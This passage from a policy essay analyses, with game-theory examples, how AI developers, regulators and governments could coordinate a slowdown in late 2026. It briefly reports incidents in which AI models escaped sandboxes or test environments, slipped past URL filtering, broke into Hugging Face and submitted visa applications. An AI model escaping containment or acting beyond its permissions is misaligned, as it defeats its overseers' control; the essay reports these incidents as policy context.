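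If users know the regulator's record and refuse AI when the regulator is lenient, a lenient regulator gets 0 instead of 4. Enforcing the rules on safe developers brings 4 − *c*, which is 3.5 when enforcement costs 0.5, so safe products, strict enforcement and adoption can last without any reward. When enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing the rules, so it stops. Alalawi and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that discerning users can sustain good regulation if it is not too expensive.

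Buscemi and colleagues then gave the three roles to language models, using either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large for all of them. When users could not see the regulator's record, the evolutionary model usually predicted trusting users, careless developers and lenient regulators, but GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt AI. Its regulators enforced more often as the reward rose and when more developers cut corners, even at the higher cost. When users could see the record, GPT-4o's agents moved towards trust, enforcement and safety, but Mistral Large's users showed little trust. Because the two models produced different results from the same payoffs, and both are far behind the models of late 2026, the test is weak evidence of how language models behave, and it is even less informative about regulators.

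*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and pay a small cost each time they check its work. The regulator is now just a fixed penalty for unsafe products. Suppose that adoption is worth 4 a round to a developer, safety costs 1, the penalty is 0.5 and the relationship could last ten rounds. If users check and leave after one unsafe round, a safe developer averages 3 a round and an unsafe one 0.35. Developers therefore choose safety, and users soon see little reason to keep checking. Once users stop, safety still earns 3 a round but cutting corners earns 3.5, so developers drift back to cutting corners. A penalty larger than the cost of safety prevents this. The paper finds that safe and widely used AI requires both such a penalty and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally.

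All these models assume that the people harmed by unsafe AI are the people who chose to use it, so customers can pressure developers by refusing to buy. This assumption limits how well the models apply to catastrophic risk. An AI system that escapes control can harm people who never used it, and its users may have been quite satisfied until then. Customers will not pressure developers to reduce that kind of risk, so reducing it depends mostly on the regulator's own incentives.

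### Europe postpones its own rules

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Such duties include managing risks, keeping records and arranging for human oversight. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

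The European Commission gave mainly practical reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, and many member states had not yet named the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for businesses. Four months earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the law, and a Commission spokesman had said there would be no pause.

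Each side could point to the other's unfinished work. Companies hesitated to spend money on compliance before they knew the standards, which industry experts were helping to write, and the Commission hesitated to enforce duties that companies did not yet know how to meet. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance 16 months before they had to, while those that had bet on a delay avoided the early expense. That gives companies more reason to bet on a delay at the next deadline, so even a delay with good practical reasons can weaken later threats of enforcement.

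Europe postponed duties for particular uses of AI, but the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which cover the frontier developers, kept their dates. The Omnibus also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, starting in December 2026. Legislators needed little more information about that harm because it had already happened to many people. Collingridge would predict that legislators act more readily on harms they have already seen, but this offers little comfort about harms too severe to let happen before acting.

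### Washington's answer

In mid-September 2026, the heads of the leading American developers said they would support a coordinated slowdown. Trump responded the next day that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

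On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. According to the text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" into laws and regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report that Trump also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

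The theory of voluntary restraint predicts that such a promise will require little of the companies if the threat behind it is weak. On the day of the signing, Trump also said he would "never stifle" the technology. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in the accord. None of the accord's steps limits how fast anyone develops AI, although the developers had asked for help with that. Just after signing, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

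In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) views the accord more favourably, calling it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the risks. The two disagree partly about the accord's purpose. The accord may improve each company's controls without making any of them more willing to slow down.

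Pressure grew a little during the autumn. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and this led to the first action by the new White House task force on AI (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At a meeting on 15 October, it adopted its charter and commissioned a report on the risks from the president's council of science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is the control of models and accountability for them (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). If the task force's 120-day clock started at that meeting, it runs out in mid-February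 2027.

On 3 December, the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. By the end of the year, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same date each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, from a Reuters dispatch). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

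The December commitments are stronger than the September ones because they include dates, which make a broken promise easier to see. They came after several incidents and a month after the Democrats won the midterm elections, when the theory predicts that companies would offer more. But a task force working through an agenda might have produced the same dates even if the threat of regulation had not changed. The companies also still write the minimum standards themselves.

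Lawsuits may meanwhile threaten developers even if Congress doesn't act. OpenAI faces a class action in California over its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic has told prospective investors to expect "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports. But lawsuits take years and can address only harms that leave someone able to sue.

### Bills in Congress, and who lobbies for what

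By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found legislators more willing to regulate than before but expected no quick result. Two weeks later, the only measure that could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

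The most developed compromise is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft bill from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

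In return for the audits, the industry would get a three-year freeze on state laws, but the freeze would also weaken its reason to want further federal rules. American developers want a federal law mainly because a single rule is easier to follow than many state ones. With state laws frozen, they would lose little if Congress never went beyond audits.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is at the other end. It would outlaw AI that surpasses humans generally and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The drafters face Collingridge's dilemma in choosing the traits, because a broad list covers products that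 millions of people already use, while a narrow one may miss the dangerous system until it exists.

The bill has not become law and has little chance of doing so soon, because Trump opposes federal legislation. By the arithmetic above, it should therefore produce little voluntary restraint, however severe its terms. Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban could put more pressure on developers than the full one if legislators find it easier to support. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

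Developers have lobbied both for and against regulation. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have made them write safety plans, submit to audits and face legal liability for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. A year later, with Anthropic's support, he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

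AI companies and their investors also fund opposing sides in elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates on the other side.

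A company that says it opposes a state bill because it prefers a federal law may be sincere, but as long as Congress does nothing, its position amounts to waiting. Companies' actions on bills with a real chance of passing are better evidence of what they want than their statements about ideal bills. Those actions suggest that the large developers accept disclosure requirements fairly readily and disagree with one another about liability. None has yet had to take a position on a bill that was about to pass and would have set a binding limit on the speed of AI development.

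### Whether regulation would serve the incumbents

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, and that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

If following a rule costs $10 million a year whatever a company's size, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $20 million spends half. The large company may gain more when smaller competitors drop out than it spends on compliance.

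Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same $10 million would be at most 2% of revenue. This answers the charge about start-ups, but not the subtler charge that the leading companies would get a law requiring only what they already do, or a slowdown that preserves their lead.

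Stock prices give a rough test of that version. If investors had thought the September proposals would protect the leaders' profits, AI stocks should have risen, but Martin reports that they fell. The test is rough because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed yet, and the companies whose shares fell include suppliers that would lose sales in any slowdown.

A company's motive doesn't settle whether a rule is good, either. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally on Sundays, both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. A limit on AI development might likewise both protect the public and enrich Anthropic. The fear of regulatory capture is a good reason to look closely at who a rule exempts, who writes the technical standards and whether a newcomer could meet them. But under the September accord, six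 of the industry's largest companies write their own standards and choose their own auditors, so fear of capture is a poor reason to prefer it.

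## Slowing down alone as a first move

A developer that wants a slowdown can start one without a law or an agreement by slowing its own work and hoping that others follow. In the models above, a firm that stops first gains only if its rival eventually stops too. Those models leave out much of a first step's possible effect, which is to change what rivals believe about the danger and about each other.

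### How one company's step could move others

A company that warns of danger may know something its rivals don't, such as how its unreleased models behave. But it would gain customers if its rivals slowed down, so they have reason to discount the warning. The economist Benjamin Hermalin studied a similar problem within teams in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998). In his model, only the leader knows how much the team's effort is worth, and the leader can convince the others by working hard first, where they can see it.

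The same idea applies to three developers who share a danger. Each unit of restraint by any of them is worth θ to the group, or θ/3 to each member, and a developer that restrains itself by *x* loses *x*²/2. If all three know θ, each stops at *x* = θ/3, where the loss from slightly more restraint would equal its own gain.

Now suppose that only developer A knows θ, and that the other two each show half as much restraint as they see from A. Each extra unit from A then brings another unit from the others combined, so A gains 2θ/3 from each unit it adds and chooses *x* = 2θ/3. The others each choose half of that, θ/3, which is what they would have chosen if they had known θ, so they are right to follow. The table shows the results when θ is 6.

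| | A's restraint | Restraint by each of the others | A's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All know the danger** | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| **Only A knows, and moves first** | 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 |

The group gets 36 when A leads by example and only 30 when everyone knows the danger from the start. Hermalin found the same advantage in his model. A has to show extra restraint to be believed, which offsets some of the free-riding. But that restraint leaves A worse off while the others gain, so A would do better if its rivals could learn about the danger some other way, for instance from an outside evaluator. The example also shows why gestures that require little sacrifice don't persuade anyone. A would like its rivals to hold back more however small the danger is, so they should believe only a step that would not be worth taking for A if the danger were small.

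A pause can also show that a company is willing to stop. In the first stag hunt table, a developer that is 60% sure its rival is willing to stop will race, because it needs to be two-thirds sure before it will pause. Suppose a willing rival would try pausing alone half the time, and an unwilling one only 10% of the time. Seeing the rival pause would raise the developer's confidence from 60% to 88%, and some of that confidence could outlast the pause.

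Rivals may also learn that a company can slow down and survive. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares, which had gone on sale to the public less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a chief executive who fears investors would have expected the shares to fall.

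Finally, once one developer has stopped, the others have a weaker excuse when they say they can't stop because their competitors won't. They can still point to the remaining competitors, though, and to China.

### What the first mover gives up

Amodei wrote in the essay that disclosed the delay that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that paused for long could lose its place. Its customers may move to a newer model, and researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may move to a company that is still building them.

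A company that falls behind may also lose influence over how others behave. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this central to a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition spreads them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. According to him, the strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into the race to the top and the race for speed at once, and that its standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate".

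In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, such as delaying a model when something looks risky. He expects that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would then take more risks.

A reader's comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrates the loss of influence with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping for good lowers that chance by 20 percentage points if nobody follows. If a joint slowdown would raise it by 15 points, to 95%, stopping is worthwhile only when the probability that others follow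 exceeds 20/35, or 57%. If the company could resume after a failed attempt and lose only 2 points, the required probability would be 2/17, or 12%.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Most of the risk in stopping alone therefore comes from being unable to start again. Suppose a developer pauses for eight weeks, losing 1 unit a week, and resumes if no rival has joined. If its rivals join, it gains 40 units. If the probability that they join is *q*, pausing is worthwhile when 40*q* is greater than 8, or *q* is greater than 20%.

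This assumes that the developer can recover its position afterwards. If customers and staff leave for good, a failed pause costs a further *L*, and the condition becomes

40*q* > 8 + (1 − *q*)*L*, or *q* > (8 + *L*)/(40 + *L*).

| Permanent loss if nobody follows | Required chance that rivals follow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 77% |

The required chance is higher still if rivals join only after catching up, because the lead is then gone even when the pause succeeds. A permanent loss of 20 raises the required chance to 70%, and if the loss exceeds 32, even a 100% chance is not enough.

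Eight weeks is an arbitrary length, and the developer could instead decide when to give up based on how long its rivals stay silent. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rivals are willing to follow, and that willing rivals have a 20% chance of joining each week. The first week then brings an 8% chance of gaining 40, which is an expected gain of 3.2 against a loss of 1. Each silent week makes it less likely that the rivals are willing. After seven such weeks, the expected gain from an eighth is smaller than the loss, if the lead is still recoverable.

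The drawback of a known end date is that a rival can gain eight weeks on whoever pauses just by continuing its own work. A rival in a stag hunt would rather join the pause than see the race resume, but a rival in a prisoner's dilemma will keep working until the pause ends.

### The debate over stopping unilaterally

From October to December 2026, several writers argued about whether safety-minded companies should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander started the debate with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies worried about AI must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, their worried employees must quit, and worried countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress alone. Alexander objects that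 SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

Alexander would prefer a global pause, and his second choice is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. He calls the alternatives to a global pause Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies first widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. A company that stops today gives up the lead it would need for this. Because Alexander thinks a global pause is unlikely, he expects much of humanity's chance of success to come from Plan C, and he thinks SURA would ruin it.

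Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is improbable. But he tentatively expects moderate versions of SURA to help even Plan C, and he thinks resignations are an effective way to raise the alarm. Events in September lend some support to his view of resignations. The heads of several leading developers called for a slowdown just after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

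The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of the proposal. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a limited pause, in which one company stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It moves the staff to product work and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and resumes if others don't join. Because the company sets its own rules, it can fit them to its existing teams, which is much easier than agreeing on rules with competitors.

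Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is always easier to ask of a company than pausing alone. The promise requires nothing at first, but someone at the company must later decide whether the others have really paused, from ambiguous evidence about competitors' intentions, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. Under his own plan, the company must also judge whether anyone has followed before it resumes. A mistake then would mean a few extra weeks of pausing or a premature restart, whereas a company waiting for clear evidence might never pause.

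On 28 November, Buterin published a moral objection to Plan C. He holds that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and that Plan C fails this test because every side believes it is the good one. The arithmetic above supports his objection. If two developers each put the chance of a good outcome at 80% under their own lead and 60% under the other's, both will refuse to stop alone, and at least one of them is wrong. Enmity between developers had the same harmful effect in the 2013 race model.

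Alexander answered that he favours bargaining and accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the next step would then be to press the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he compares SURA to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers a different comparison. Some drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the citizens.

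The analogies differ on whether the careful side adds to the danger. Ukraine's army does not make Russia's more dangerous to Ukraine by fighting on, but a careful developer that races may lose control of its own AI and push its rivals to hurry. Alexander's case is strong if a careful winner would greatly reduce the risk, but it is weak if nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely. Neither set of analogies can settle how much care would help, because that depends on the technology.

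Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, made a broader case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safety research takes time, so if each new generation of AI arrives before people can make it safe, the result is disaster. He therefore wants the world to at least have the option of slowing down, which he calls "building the brakes". He considers this idealised case quite strong and thinks the hard questions are practical.

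Several of the dangers on Carlsmith's list apply to a company that stops alone. It may let authoritarian states gain an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Chips and ideas may also accumulate during a pause, causing a jump in progress when the pause ends. His main worry about international restraint is that it would concentrate power in a few hands. That worry applies less to a company pausing alone, because this needs no new authority.

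Some researchers want a whole country to make the first move. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing the race. This is Irving's limited pause on a larger scale, and American politicians who think the lead over China is small would see more to lose from it.

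### OpenAI's two pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system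 to look for others. The pause ended on 1 October.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running throughout the pause, according to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), so the company lost little immediate revenue. But OpenAI abandoned the affected training run for good, and by mid-September it had put off its plan to sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported.

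Neither pause was a trial of the kind Irving describes. OpenAI made its restart depend on repairs, and rivals had no influence over how long the pause lasted. A competitor could also conclude that OpenAI had weak controls without learning anything about whether its own models were dangerous.

Anthropic slowed some of its work in the same period, but after incidents of its own. It had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got out of test environments. Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and pausing non-essential training. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face seems to have influenced Anthropic more than OpenAI's pauses did. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that called for slower progress, gives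 that incident as one of two reasons for Amodei's change of mind and urges every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. The other reason is the growing speed at which AI helps to build better AI.

The September pause also illustrates Irving's point about conditional promises. Three months after Anthropic made its conditional promise in June, a leading rival stopped most work on its best models for several days, by its own account. Whether that met Anthropic's condition, even in part, was a matter of judgement, and a company that preferred to carry on could easily decide that it did not.

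### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic's delay was closer to leading by example, because no incident forced it. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

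Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland estimates that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If the company kept to the two-week wait as AI took over more of the research, the wait would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company that releases a model late can lose many customers even if its research is barely behind.

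The delay will persuade rivals only if they also believe that the developer is giving something up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, and even a sincere pause does little to get rivals to follow if they suspect it was convenient.

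Anthropic is not offering to go much further alone. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

### An offer that a rival promised to match

The clearest example of one developer responding to another's first move is on outside inspection. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said this access was the key to verifying any promise about pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. ABC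 News reported that he also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety.

About a month later, on 15 October, Anthropic began by opening its offices to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The six-person METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

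The first results appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust. Anthropic has therefore largely delivered the access it promised, but the public has gained much less.

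About two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will work under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

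Many safety researchers think this falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that they lack employees' access. It also points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which makes it harder to credit Anthropic's example for the pilot. The example probably prompted Altman's promise, which came within days of Amodei's essay and before the accord, but the accord may have done more to shape what OpenAI delivered.

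Admitting evaluators also requires a developer to give up far less than pausing would, and it doesn't reduce the company's lead if the evaluators keep its secrets. A rival's willingness to match that step is therefore only weak evidence that it would match a pause. Access could still make a later pause more credible, because METR now has staff at each of the two companies or an agreement to place them there. If both companies allowed it, evaluators there could confirm to each company that the other had stopped a training run, without revealing how the model works.

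## Conditional commitments: acting only if others do

A developer that is unwilling to stop first can still promise to stop if its rivals do. The condition protects it from pausing while a rival continues, but whether the promise works depends largely on details that public versions tend to leave out, such as when everyone would stop and who would decide whether the others had stopped.

### Two promises, two outcomes

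Suppose developer A promises to pause if and only if developer B pauses, and B makes the same promise about A. They keep their promises if both pause or both race, and break them only if one pauses alone. If each waits for the other to pause first, they can race indefinitely without breaking a promise.

Developers who each promise to pause only if the others do still need something else to lead them to a joint pause. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon's only advantage over one o'clock is that each person expects the other to think of it. A date can coordinate developers in the same way. If each promises to stop on 1 March provided that all have signed by 1 February, then once all have signed,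 they can keep their promises only by pausing together.

Agreeing on a date to pause is enough in a stag hunt, where no developer wants to race if its rival has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise to pause must also be binding. In the earlier example, each developer gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each can choose whether to sign an enforceable contract to pause if the other signs too.

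| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **A refuses** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Signing never leaves a developer worse off, and the developer gains 2 if the other also signs. A developer that refuses can't exploit one that has signed, because the signer is then free to race. Both refusing is still an equilibrium, though, because signing alone doesn't change either developer's payoff.

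Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) that, in any two-player game, conditional commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Some of these outcomes are poor, and the players still have to settle on one. The theorem also assumes that the commitments are binding, and making them binding is the hard part for AI developers.

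Schelling suggested a partial substitute for enforcement. If two parties each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they pay in small instalments, each can test the other while risking only a little money. Developers could likewise divide an eight-week pause into one-week steps, so that a cheated developer would lose one week instead of eight. This works only while both expect more steps to come, because in a prisoner's dilemma each would gain by skipping the last step.

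Conditional promises can also set how much restraint everyone shows. Before the Paris climate conference, MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft argued in *Price Carbon — I Will If You Will* (2015) that countries should negotiate a common carbon price that each would adopt if the others did, instead of each choosing its own pledge.

The earlier example of three developers shows why this helps. Each unit of restraint was worth 2 to every developer, and a developer that restrained itself by *x* lost *x*²/2. Acting separately, each chose 2 units of restraint and had a net benefit of 10. Suppose instead that each names a level and the lowest one binds all three. Raising the common level by one unit adds three units of restraint in total, worth 6 to each developer, so each names 6 and has a net benefit of 18.

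However, the least worried developer controls the result. If one of the three values a unit at only 1, it names 3 and ends with 4.5, the same as it would have had without any agreement. If the other two made a pact without it, it would get 8.5, so it has no reason to join unless the others would refuse to go ahead without it or would offer it something extra.

### A pledge among five firms

Suppose five firms are considering a pledge to slow down. If all five race, each gets 0, and if all five slow down, each gets 6. If four slow down and one races, the four get 3 each and the racer gets 9.

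If the pledge takes effect only when all five firms sign, a firm that signs gives up nothing unless the other four sign too. If they do, it gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing, so no firm gains by staying out.

If four signatures are enough, a firm whose rivals have all signed gets 6 by joining them and 9 by staying out, so each firm would like to be the one that stays out. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, each signs with 80% probability, and the pledge takes effect only 74% of the time. A firm's average payoff is about 3.7, compared with 6 under the stricter rule.

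The stricter rule has its own weakness, because it lets any one firm block the pledge. Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, such as a chief executive who thinks the danger is imaginary, and otherwise signs. A pledge that needs all five firms then succeeds 59% of the time, and one that needs four succeeds 92% of the time. Requiring all five works better against free-riders, but allowing one absence works better against sincere objectors, and AI developers include both.

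Even under the stricter rule, firms may not bother to sign if each expects the others not to. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). An organiser promises to pay everyone who signed if the pledge gets too few signatures. With a payment of 1, a firm in the example gains by signing whether or not the others do, so all five sign and the organiser pays nothing. If four signatures are enough, the same payment raises the chance of success only from 74% to 77%, because it does little to offset what a firm gains by staying out while the other four sign.

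The payment must also cover whatever a firm loses by signing a pledge that fails. Investors might conclude from a signature that the company is ready to give up revenue. If a trillion-dollar company lost 0.1% of its value, it would lose $1 billion, more than most organisers could pay.

In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (2018), Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler let each participant state how many people in total must contribute before he or she will. The mechanism then selects the largest group whose conditions are all met, so it always chooses joint action over joint inaction when the promises allow both. In their laboratory experiments, groups that used the mechanism contributed more than groups that could make only unconditional contributions.

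Suppose the five firms ask for totals of 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 participants. All five then slow down. But if one of the firms that asked for 5 refuses, the other drops out, which leaves three. The firm that asked for 4 then drops out too. The last two each need a third participant, so they also drop out, and the one refusal has ended the whole agreement.

### What the companies have promised

Some clauses in the leading developers' safety policies commit a company to restraint if its rivals show restraint, and others let it relax its commitments if they don't.

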